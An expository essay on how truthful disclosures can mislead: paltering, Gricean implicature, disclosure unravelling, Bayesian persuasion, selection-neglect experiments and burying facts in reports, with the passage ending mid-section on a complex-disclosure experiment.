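# How true information can deceive: burying, timing, scandal and missing causal links in disclosure

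## Lying, misleading and withholding

Disclosure means making information available to an audience that has a claim to it or will act on it. Companies disclose accounts to shareholders, surgeons disclose risks to patients, and governments publish inspection reports. A disclosure can fail because something in it is false, or because the audience draws a false conclusion even though every sentence is true.

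In 362 the Roman emperor Julian condemned Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, who fled up the Nile by boat. *The Ecclesiastical History of Theodoret* relates that an officer came after him with orders to kill him, and that Athanasius, hearing that the officer was close, told his steersman to turn round and row back towards him. When the boats met, the officer asked how far off Athanasius was. Athanasius got rid of him by answering, "Not far." The answer was true, but the officer took it to mean that Athanasius was somewhere ahead.

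### The terms, tried on one case

Athanasius did not lie, at least in the usual sense. The philosopher James Mahon sets out the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008): to lie is to make a statement that you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Athanasius would have lied if he had answered, "He is two days ahead of you, in the desert." Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. Mahon gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied, even though his statement was true and deceived nobody about where the man was.

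A rival version of the Nile story shows how easily a misleading answer can become a lie. In Socrates Scholasticus's *Church History*, the bishop's companions gave the answer and added that the pursuers would soon overtake him if they hurried. The companions knew that hurrying onward would take the officer away from Athanasius. Their first remark was true, but the addition was a lie, or so close to one that only a very literal reader would say otherwise.

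Deception is causing a false belief, on most accounts intentionally. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed. If the officer had recognised Athanasius, the bishop would have tried to deceive him and failed. Deception does not need words; Athanasius might, for example, have deceived the officer by wearing a fisherman's cloak. Philosophers call it paltering to actively use true statements to create a false impression, as Athanasius did when he said "not far".

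Logicians have a compact way of showing the difference. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews several attempts to write these ideas in symbols and prefers a definition of lying with three parts:

C<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

In a lie, speaker *i* communicates *p* to hearer *j*, believes that *p* is false, and intends *j* to believe *p*. In a palter, the speaker communicates one proposition and intends the hearer to believe another. Athanasius tells the officer that Athanasius is not far off (*p*), which he believes, and intends the officer to believe that Athanasius is up ahead (*q*), which he knows is false. Because *p* is true, checking it would reveal no error.

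Changing the story illustrates the remaining terms. If Athanasius had said, "He took a boat for the Thebaid", he would have told a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a qualifying fact. He had set out for that region upriver but had since turned back. If he had refused to answer, he would have been withholding, or not providing information, and the officer might have rowed on without forming any new belief. Heidenreich's everyday example of withholding is an estate agent who does not mention that the last tenant moved out because of noisy neighbours.

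Finally, suppose the officer had asked an honest ferryman, who had seen the bishop's boat go by and did not know that it had turned. The ferryman says "Not far", meaning up ahead. His answer is misleading because it tends to produce a false belief, and an answer can be misleading even if nobody intends it to be.

Some philosophers draw the boundaries differently. Sissela Bok defined a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated", which would make Athanasius a liar. Thomas Carson, by contrast, does not require an intention to deceive. In his example, a student denies cheating to a dean who plainly knows the truth, because the dean punishes only those who confess. The student does not expect anyone to believe him, but Carson thinks he is still lying. The narrower traditional sense is more useful for disclosure because it separates cases in which a fact-checker would find an error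 from those in which they would find none. It leaves open whether a palter is any less wrong than a lie.

### What hearers add to the words

The officer went wrong by making an inference of a kind that people make all day. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of it. Talk, he argued, is normally a cooperative effort, and people who take part in it expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He called this the Cooperative Principle and sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings:

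- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Because hearers expect all this, speakers can convey more than they say. Grice called this extra meaning an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She hasn't said that she will stay away, but Alan assumes that her reply is relevant to his question. The most natural way for it to be relevant is if work will keep her from the party, so he concludes that she is not going. If Barb has no work to do, she has lied. If she does have to work but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she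 has misled Alan without lying.

Speakers can fail to observe one of Grice's conversational maxims in several ways. They can break it so blatantly that the hearer looks for another meaning, as with irony. They can opt out and say so, as in Grice's example "my lips are sealed". They can also violate it quietly, and Grice observed that speakers who do this are liable to mislead. The hearer still assumes that the speaker is cooperating and draws conclusions on that basis.

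A paltering speaker can exploit each of these expectations. Under Quantity, "some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, since a speaker who knew that all did would be expected to say so. A manufacturer whose products all failed a safety test could therefore mislead by truthfully reporting that some of them failed. An honest speaker can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did", but a palterer leaves it uncorrected. Athanasius relied on the same expectation when he answered "not far", because the officer reasonably assumed that a man who could have said "here" would have done so.

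Saying too much can also mislead. Grice was unsure whether it breaks any rule, since it may only waste time, but he noted that hearers may think the speaker had a particular reason for including the extra information and try to work out what it was.

In a case that Mahon takes from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, a true answer misleads because the listener assumes it is relevant. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. John takes her answer to mean "no", because otherwise the illness would have nothing to do with his question.

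Quality covers evidence as well as truth, so a speaker can abuse this expectation with true words. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent says that previous tenants were satisfied, though he never met them. If they happened to be satisfied, his words are true, but the customer still wrongly believes that he knows they were. A speaker can also deceive with the truth when the hearer expects a lie. In an old joke that Mahon retells, Pavel tells the suspicious Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim is sure that Pavel said Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, so he concludes that Pavel really is going to Pinsk and accuses him of lying. If Trofim had assumed only that Pavel was lying about his destination, he would have settled on Minsk and been deceived by a true statement.

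Manner includes the order in which events are reported. "The auditor left the firm and criticised its accounts" and "The auditor criticised the firm's accounts and left" report the same two events. Most readers will assume the events happened in the order given, and many will assume the first led to the second.

Hearers have these expectations, but it is less clear why they are entitled to them. Grice considered treating conversation as a sort of contract, like the understanding between two people mending a car together, but gave the idea up because quarrels and letters do not fit it. He hoped to show instead that anyone who wants to inform or influence others has reason to follow the maxims, though he admitted that he was not certain of it. Later critics, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, add that the maxims predict implicatures that nobody draws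 and often conflict with each other; some of these critics explain the inferences by custom. Both sides accept that "some" commonly suggests "not all", but they disagree about why. *Breaking Democracy*, a lecture on political deception (Chadwick, 2022), cites laboratory studies in which most people assumed by default that others were telling the truth. The officer on the Nile relied on the answer he was given, although he had no reason to think that a stranger in a boat owed him help.

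### Whether deception needs an intention

The honest ferryman caused the same false belief as Athanasius, but philosophers disagree about whether he deceived the officer. Jonathan Adler, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow that a person can deceive by accident or by mistake. Carson and many others hold that deception, like lying, must be intentional, and they use "mislead" for both deliberate and accidental cases.

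The argument for requiring intention is that the concept is too broad without it. Mahon points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false includes a white object that looks red under a coloured light. It also includes a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Calling the speaker a deceiver seems unfair. But the listener is just as misinformed when the speaker is innocent, and someone who cares mainly about what audiences end up believing may see little reason to make the concept depend on the speaker's intention.

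A person can also deceive intentionally without knowing that the belief they cause is false. Carson considers a definition on which a person deceives by intentionally causing someone to believe a falsehood that the deceiver does not believe to be true. In one of his examples, a man with no opinion about whether a bridge is safe persuades a woman that it is, when it is actually dangerous. An organisation that vouches for a product it has never inspected is in a similar position. Chadwick goes further and lists wilful ignorance as a variety of deception. People in power practise it when they deliberately avoid evidence so that they can later say they did not know.

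An institution's lawyers, engineers and press officers may each cut a sentence from a report for their own reasons, without any of them intending the false impression that the finished report leaves. If deception requires intention, nobody may have deceived the readers, even though they are mistaken. "Misleading" is the safer word when there is evidence of the effect on the audience but little evidence of anyone's purpose.

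Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, argues that disinformation is misleading information whose function is to mislead. It must be likely to create false beliefs, and not by accident. An honest newspaper error is not disinformation, because the newspaper neither meant to mislead its readers nor benefited from misleading them. The function can come either from the source's intention or from the benefit the source gets when people are misled, so the definition can cover a practice that persists because it benefits the source, even if nobody planned it.

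Fallis's definition also doesn't require disinformation to be false. He criticises earlier accounts for excluding what he calls true disinformation. One of these, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, defined disinformation as false content purposefully conveyed to mislead. On Fallis's view, a campaign made up of accurate statements could still be disinformation, provided that their function was to mislead people.

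### Whether ignorance is enough

Chisholm and Feehan widened the concept of deception in another direction. They called it positive deception when someone acquires or keeps a false belief, and negative deception when someone loses a true belief or never gets it. Hiding part of a newspaper so that a relative does not learn of a distant earthquake is negative deception. They also held that people can deceive by omission, by allowing any of these things to happen. For example, a news story might say that a chief executive resigned for health reasons when the board had forced the executive out for mismanaging funds. If colleagues who know this let someone go on believing the story, they deceive that person by omission, and the deception is positive because the person keeps a false belief.

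Mahon doubts that negative deception, in which someone is kept ignorant of a truth, is deception at all. Keeping someone from learning that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia may be wrong, but it doesn't give them a false belief, such as that the capital is Riga. Chadwick agrees that neither ignorance nor secrecy amounts to deception, although he counts withholding among the techniques deceivers use.

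The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted on the page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes a position between the two. He holds that withholding information is deception where it misleads the uninformed person "into drawing a false conclusion". This seems the most useful test for disclosure, and Grice's account helps explain why it matters so often. If a relative who always passes on the news mentions no earthquake, you may come to believe that there was none, but you would infer very little from a stranger's silence. The more firmly an audience expects to hear of something, the more readily it will take silence to mean that nothing happened, and withholding then produces a false belief just as a palter does.

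According to Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026), the philosopher Mona Simion defines disinformation by its disposition to generate ignorance, rather than false belief. A person can lose knowledge without gaining a false belief, by coming to doubt something true. A local journalist who reports, accurately and in good faith, that a few scientists dispute a vaccine's safety may leave viewers unsure of what they had good reason to believe. On Simion's account, that report can be disinformation. In *On Conceptual Disinformation*, Simion and Kelp (2026) argue against both Fallis and the older definitions that disinformation requires neither an intention to mislead nor a function of misleading, because convinced conspiracy theorists and opaque AI systems can spread it. They add that clever campaigns do not rely on false content, since most people are better at spotting blunt falsehoods than subtly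 misleading material.

The breadth of Simion's account is also its weakness, because it counts some ordinary, accurate reports as disinformation. An accurate report of heavy traffic may make a host doubt that a guest will arrive on time, when the guest actually set out early. The report has lowered the host's confidence in something true, but hardly anyone would call it disinformation. In response, Rambod and colleagues propose a hybrid that combines Fallis's attention to function with Simion's attention to what the audience knows. For disclosure, Simion's account is most helpful as a reminder that true information can leave an audience worse off even if it does not lead them to believe anything false.

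### From conversation to institutions

Grice's examples mostly involve two people and a question. A company's annual report isn't written to answer a single question, and investors, customers, regulators and journalists read it for different purposes and with different background knowledge. An accountant may easily understand a technical qualification that means nothing to a customer. The same true sentence can therefore inform one reader and mislead another, which makes it hard to say what information is "enough" or "relevant".

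Alan can ask Barb, "So you're not coming?", and she must then lie, own up or visibly dodge. Readers of an official statement can seldom ask a follow-up question like this. Chadwick describes how BBC journalists tested the British government's promise to "build 40 new hospitals" by 2030. An obscure official document told health service bodies to describe new wings and major refurbishments as new hospitals. The journalists had to write to every hospital trust to establish that, on the plans of the time, only three entirely new hospitals would be built by the deadline.

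Institutions also have legal duties to publish. A speaker in conversation can refuse to discuss a subject, but a company that must report serious losses cannot refuse to disclose them, and investors who know of the duty will take the absence of losses from a report as evidence that there were none. A further legal rule covers half-truths. An institution that would be penalized for lying or for silence still has considerable freedom in how it presents the truth.

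Burying an important fact means disclosing it among so much other material, so obscurely or in such scattered pieces that the audience will probably miss it or its importance. Timing misleads when the discloser releases a fact while the audience is distracted or after it has already acted. A scandal here means a true revelation of discreditable conduct that draws more suspicion or attention than the facts support. A missing causal link is an omitted fact about what caused what, which the audience fills in wrongly.

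## Why true evidence deceives real audiences but not perfectly rational ones

An institution that cannot risk lying can still choose which truths to publish, but it may gain very little from that choice. When a company keeps quiet about facts that its audience knows it has and could publish, the audience will suspect that the facts are bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions this suspicion leads companies to disclose everything, a result economists call unravelling.

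### How silence unravels

Suppose used bicycles come in four equally common grades, worth £100, £200, £400 and £1,000. Every seller has a mechanic's certificate stating the grade, which they can show or hide but cannot forge. Buyers can't tell the grades apart by looking, and they pay whatever they expect a bicycle to be worth.

If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average of the four values, £425. That can't last:

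1. The owner of a £1,000 bicycle would lose £575 by accepting the average price, so she shows her certificate.
2. Buyers now know that a bicycle without a certificate on show is not worth £1,000. The other three grades average £233, so the owner of a £400 bicycle shows his certificate too.
3. Only the £100 and £200 bicycles are left, and they average £150. The owner of a £200 bicycle therefore shows her certificate.
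4. Silence now means £100. The last seller may as well keep quiet, because buyers already know what he has.

Each of these sellers wants to avoid being grouped with sellers of worse goods, so none of them needs to be honest by temperament. They also don't have to go through the steps one at a time, because buyers who can follow the reasoning will assume the worst about any seller who stays silent from the start.

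Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. He may also be vague, such as by saying that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard. The buyer then concludes that the product only just meets the standard.

Let *v* be the value that the full data would support, and *p* the value that the buyer infers from the salesman's report. The salesman could always have shown everything and obtained *v*, so *p* is never lower than *v*. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports will be right on average, so *p* and *v* have the same average across all the products the salesman might be selling. The two must therefore be equal every time, and the salesman gains nothing by holding anything back.

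### What the argument needs

The result depends on several conditions:

- Disclosers cannot lie, and each can prove how good their own product is.
- The audience knows that the discloser has the facts.
- Disclosure costs little or nothing.
- The audience can take in everything the discloser might show it.
- The audience responds to small differences in quality, for instance by paying slightly more for a slightly better product.
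- The audience knows what the discloser would like it to believe, and reads silence accordingly.

The condition about proof requires more than ruling out lies. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, because some disclosers then have no message that sets them apart. If mechanics certified only that a bicycle was roadworthy, the owner of the £1,000 bicycle could not show that hers was worth more than any other roadworthy one.

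Uncertainty about what the discloser knows is probably the most important gap for institutions. Suppose that half of all bicycle sellers never had a certificate. Buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers who are hiding a bad one, so the owners of £100 and £200 bicycles can now keep quiet. Buyers will pay £333 for an uncertified bicycle, which is the average value of the uncertified bicycles on sale. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) says a common theme of the research is that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence there is and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. Milgrom's model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he himself called an extreme assumption. A company can easily prove that its product passed a particular test, but it will struggle to prove that it ran no others.

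Full disclosure is still possible when disclosing costs money. Suppose again that every seller has a certificate, but showing it costs £60. The owner of a £200 bicycle would be left with £140 if she showed hers. If buyers take silence to mean £100, she will pay to show the certificate. If they take it to mean £150, the average of the two lowest grades, she will keep quiet. Either expectation would turn out to be correct. Full disclosure becomes impossible only when the cost rises above £100, because she would then do better to let buyers think she had the worst bicycle. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves more generally that costs rule out unravelling only if some disclosers would end up worse off than if they had revealed the worst possible information for free.

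Even small costs can prevent full disclosure when neighbouring cases are nearly alike. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers people who hold an exact reading of a changing quantity and privately know how old the reading is. If the quantity tends to drift back towards its average, an old reading is worth almost the same as a slightly older one. Any positive cost of certifying the date then prevents full disclosure. Instead, people with fresh readings certify the date, while people with stale ones stay silent.

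The unravelling can also stop when the audience has only a few options, a possibility that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explores. Suppose the price of every bicycle is fixed at £300 and the buyer decides only whether to buy. The average bicycle is worth £425, so the buyer will buy one without seeing a certificate, and the owner of the £1,000 bicycle gains nothing by proving its value.

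In all these cases the buyer knows less than the seller but has no systematically false belief. Someone who pays £333 for an uncertified bicycle may get one worth £100, but she knew this could happen, and the price reflected that risk. The sellers have withheld information from her without deceiving her.

### Persuading a judge who understands the method

A discloser who has to report every result may still be able to choose which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much this choice can influence a fully rational audience, one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows that the discloser designed the evidence to sway it.

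In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and must then report the full outcome truthfully.

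With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because guilt is less likely than innocence. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead her to convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
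|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 50% | 0% | 30% on average |

When the result points to guilt, the judge works out that the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, which is just enough to convict because the model assumes that she convicts at even odds. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. The prosecutor cannot do better, because if the investigation implicated even one more innocent person, the chance of guilt given an incriminating result would fall below half and the judge would stop convicting.

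The judge's beliefs are still right on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four, which averages to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants. Under Bayes' rule, this average must hold for any investigation, but the prosecutor can choose how the beliefs are spread around it and picks the spread that produces the most convictions.

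The judge gets 70 cases out of 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Because of the investigation, she sends 30 innocent people to prison instead of letting 30 guilty people go free. That may be a grave injustice, but it is hard to call it deception, because she believes what the evidence warrants about each defendant. If she instead thought the investigation always found the truth, the same truthful reports would deceive her, because she would be certain of guilt in 60 cases and wrong in 30 of them.

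The example depends on the prosecutor choosing the investigation openly and sticking to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with real cases. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcome is the same even if the discloser can hide the result, provided that the audience knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the discloser reports. The judge would then be like the bicycle buyer, who knows that there is a certificate in the drawer. No other way of communicating with a rational audience would give the discloser more influence, so 60 per cent is the maximum.

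The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes before seeing the evidence. In a variant from Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor does not know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40 per cent of them. The share of guilty defendants could still be 20 per cent, if only half of those convicted are guilty and everyone acquitted is innocent, or close to 70 per cent, if everyone convicted is guilty and so are nearly half of those acquitted.

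### Three passes out of ten

Unlike the prosecutor's judge, readers of a product report often don't know how the evidence came about. In a simple example of why this matters, a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe product passes a test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The company runs the test ten times and publishes exactly three passes.

A trusting reader assumes that there were three tests. A safe product would pass all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Because safe and unsafe were equally likely to begin with, the reader can compare these two numbers directly:

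0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85

She concludes that the product is 85 per cent likely to be safe.

A better-informed reader knows that the company ran ten tests and picked three passes to fill the space available. All he learns is that there were at least three passes to pick from. A safe product fails to produce three passes less than once in a million attempts. For an unsafe product, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of passes and failures is equally likely, and only 56 of them contain fewer than three passes. An unsafe product therefore yields three passes with probability 968 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.945. His calculation is:

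1 ÷ (1 + 0.945) ≈ 0.51

The three passes have barely moved the buyer from even odds, and rightly, because nearly every unsafe product could have supplied them. Milgrom analysed this situation more generally. If the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's data points, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. When every published result is a pass, he can infer almost nothing about the others from that assumption.

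A still more suspicious reader might ask why the company stopped at three. If it could freely have published more passes, the unravelling argument applies, and three published passes mean seven failures. An unsafe product is about 13,000 times more likely than a safe one to pass exactly three tests out of ten, so this reader would be almost certain that the product was unsafe. The 51 per cent figure is correct only if the company had some other reason to stop at three, such as a form with room for only three results.

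Publishing all ten results would have been far more informative. Nine passes would justify 98 per cent confidence that the product was safe, eight would justify 82 per cent, and seven only 33 per cent.

The trusting reader breaks the rule that kept the judge's beliefs right on average. If half of all products are safe, companies will be able to find three passes in about 97 per cent of cases, and each time she will be 85 per cent confident that the product is safe. Her average confidence is therefore at least 83 per cent, when it should be 50. Although every result she read was genuine, the companies' selection has made her predictably overconfident that products are safe.

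### How people read silence

Buyers who didn't consider why an owner had stayed silent would pay £425 for any uncertified bicycle. The owners of the three lower grades would then all stay silent. Their bicycles are worth £233 on average, so buyers would overpay by about £192. Whether unravelling protects buyers depends on how many of them fail to consider the reason for an owner's silence.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. The experimenters also asked both sides about their beliefs. Receivers' actions closely followed their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant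 and were not simply careless in acting on it.

How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they said they expected receivers to act, and on average their predictions were accurate. They understood the logic of unravelling but correctly judged that receivers would not apply it, which made keeping quiet the better choice for a sender with bad news.

### How people read selected evidence

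An audience may find silence odd, but readers who are shown selected evidence can easily forget that there is more. Selection neglect means judging the evidence shown without allowing for how it was chosen. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) measured selection neglect under conditions that made correcting for it about as easy as possible.

In an experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. If a participant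 guessed above 100, any number they had not seen had to be 50, 70 or 90, so a sensible participant would count it as 70, the average of those three.

The 74 people in this group had to remember to account for the missing numbers without a reminder. A control group of 38 saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 standing in for each missing one. The two groups therefore had the same information. In one task, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two were missing. Counting each missing number as 70 gives an average of 110, while the visible numbers alone average 130. The median estimate was 110 in the control group and 120 in the group that saw only the selected numbers.

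Enke expressed the error on a scale:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct answer + χ × average of visible numbers + random error

Here χ (chi) is 0 for someone who corrects fully and 1 for someone who ignores the missing numbers. Selection raised χ by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. The mistake lowered the expected payment for an estimate from €10.32 in the control group to €6.33 in the selected group.

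Participants made about half the necessary correction on average, but few consistently corrected by half. Across three versions of the experiment, 53 per cent of participants followed a rule stable enough to classify, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or did not correct at all. A selective report may therefore leave some readers with the right belief and others badly misled, with few in between.

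People could generally do the arithmetic. When Enke asked participants directly for the likely average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 per cent answered correctly. The missing numbers did not seem to come to mind. In another version, the source picked the visible numbers at random, so participants only had to count each missing number as 100. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see.

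A hint that contained no new information reduced neglect considerably. Enke told people, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the draws that the source had not shown them. Median neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1, but mean neglect fell only from 0.5 to 0.3, so some people evidently needed more than a reminder.

Feedback did not help in this experiment. Another 75 participants first completed six practice tasks, and after each round they saw their estimates, the true answers and what they would have earned. They then neglected the missing numbers as much as people without the practice. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, say that receivers in their game lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. One possible explanation is that receivers who find out what a silent sender was hiding learn directly what silence means. Enke's participants saw that their estimates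 were wrong, but the feedback did not show that the missing numbers were the reason.

The main findings also held in a similar set of experiments that Enke had run earlier, in which the true value depended on 15 draws. Participants in those experiments saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected evidence, and could then revise their own. Most kept their first answer even when the others disagreed.

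These were laboratory games with small stakes, and people may take more care over a medical decision or a large investment. But Enke's participants, unlike readers of the product report, knew that numbers were missing, how many there were and what rule the source had used to choose them. A reminder to think about unpublished tests does little for someone who doesn't know whether there were any. If the report included the phrase "three of ten tests", readers would be reminded of the unpublished tests and know how many there were.

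Enke also found that the neglect gets worse when the numbers are harder to work with. Low numbers were always 70, while high numbers were all 130 in a simple version of the task and ranged from 104 to 150 in a harder one. After a high guess, participants in both versions only had to remember that any missing number was a 70. Neglect was still 0.2 to 0.3 points higher in the harder version, even though people spent longer on it. Cutting the number of draws from six to two reduced neglect by a similar amount. People who were busy adding up the numbers they saw were less likely to think about the missing ones.

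## Burying important facts among too many others

Enke's participants misjudged the average because some of the numbers were missing from their screens. Readers can make a similar mistake even when every fact is disclosed, if the discloser has buried the important one among many others.

Suppose a water company finds that the tap water in one street, Mill Lane, contains more lead than the law allows, and that it must include the result in its annual report on water quality. It could bury the result in at least four ways:

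- It could rely on bulk, and print the result as one row in a table of the year's 9,000 tests.
- It could choose an obscure place, such as a note to an appendix about laboratory staffing.
- It could use difficult language: "One determinand (Pb) exceeded its PCV at a single supply point." A water chemist would understand this at once, but few residents would.
- It could scatter the fact in pieces, with a failed test at "site 7" on page 12, a list on page 90 that identifies site 7 as Mill Lane, and an annex showing that the test was for lead.

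A determined resident could still learn the truth from the report, so none of these is secrecy. The company can also defend itself later by pointing to the page where it disclosed the facts, which it could not do if it had kept them secret.

It is harder to tell burying from honest thoroughness. A conscientious company might also print all 9,000 results for researchers, but it would put the finding about lead, with the name of the street, on the first page. A rough test is whether the company would object if someone moved the sentence about lead to the front. A company that was only being thorough might think the move unnecessary but would have little reason to object.

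Organisations can also bury facts by accident. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016) calls information visible when someone has recorded it, the organisation has approved its release, and outsiders can find and interpret it. The paper proposes that transparency, meaning outsiders' ability to follow how an organisation reached its decisions, rises with visibility only up to a point and then falls, as the mass of material overwhelms readers. This contradicts the usual assumption that more visibility brings more transparency. The paper calls the resulting opacity inadvertent when nobody intended it, and strategic when an organisation that has to be open releases so much that readers lose sight of what it wants to hide. If deception must be intentional, only strategic opacity deceives, though both can mislead.

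Arrangement alone can have the same effect. Stohl and colleagues describe how, in the early 1970s, one of the catalogues at the London School of Economics library listed books in order of arrival. Every book was listed, but a reader might have to go through all the titles to find a particular one. Their conceptual article presents no new data, so it does not establish where the turning point lies or how often organisations pass it.

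### When burying deceives

At first sight, burying looks like an inefficient way of withholding. Some residents fail to learn about the lead, but ignorance is not a false belief. The argument that burying can also deceive has four steps:

1. Readers expect a discloser to put important facts where they will notice them.
2. They therefore take a fact without prominence to be unimportant, and if they notice nothing alarming, they conclude that there was nothing alarming to report.
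3. The discloser knows that the fact is important and can foresee what readers will conclude.
4. By burying the fact, the discloser knowingly causes a false belief.

The argument starts from Grice's point that hearers expect a cooperative speaker to say what matters and avoid obscurity. A resident who finds the note in the staffing appendix knows about the lead in her water, so the company has not kept her ignorant. But she reasons that nobody would put a serious health risk there, so she keeps filling her baby's bottle from the tap.

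Where readers expect to find a fact depends on the kind of document. US companies' annual reports have set sections for risks and legal proceedings. A lawsuit disclosed on page 60 is not buried if the legal proceedings section is there, but one disclosed on page 5 might be if it appears in a paragraph about office leases.

Burying a result in a water report can deceive some readers and merely fail to inform others. A reader who glances at the cover and sees no warning is deceived if she concludes from this that the water is safe, but only left ignorant if she never considers the question. Burying the result makes no difference to a reader who recycles the report unread, because he would have missed a warning on the cover too.

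A discloser who is legally required to publish everything may not fit the third step. The clerk who compiles the table of 9,000 results may have no idea that one row matters. The report is then misleading, but nobody has set out to deceive. Harvard Magazine (2019) points out that companies also have strong incentives to include even the tiniest details, because investors can sue them for leaving out foreseeable problems.

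But a duty to publish everything explains a report's length better than its arrangement. The water company has to print 9,000 rows, but it can usually write a summary too. If it knows about the lead and leaves it out of the summary, the duty to publish doesn't excuse the omission. The case is harder if the company's lawyers advise against any summary because a court might later fault it for leaving something out. The company foresees that residents will overlook the lead but doesn't intend them to. Whether it deceives them depends on whether a deceiver must intend the false belief or only knowingly cause it.

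A hostile reader expects no help from the discloser, so he is not reassured by where a fact appears. Lawyers and journalists speak of a document dump when someone answers an opponent's request with a great mass of unsorted material. In 2007, committees of the US Congress asked the Department of Justice how it had come to dismiss several federal prosecutors, and the department handed over many unsorted and often irrelevant papers. Josh Marshall, a journalist with a political website, asked his readers to help search the pages and post what they found. Searching took time, and the readers may have missed things, but they did not assume that such a large, unsorted pile contained nothing important. Its size might have reassured members of the public who heard only that the department had released thousands of pages.

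### Suspicious readers who still guess wrong

Suspicion protects readers less than one might expect. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports an experiment in which senders had to tell the truth but could make it laborious to read. The 294 participants each played 30 rounds, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 10 and showed it only to the sender. The receiver then guessed the number. Both knew that the receiver earned more for a closer guess and the sender earned more for a higher one.

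The sender chose only the length of the report, from 1 to 20 numbers. The computer filled the report with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. If the secret number was 3, the shortest report would show just a 3, while the longest would show 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to work out the secret number. After each round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the receiver's guess.

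Senders used reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time. By the logic of unravelling, long reports should not have helped them, because receivers would take such reports as a sign of a low number. More than 72 per cent of reports contained at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, and more than 72 per cent contained five or fewer when it was 9 or 10.

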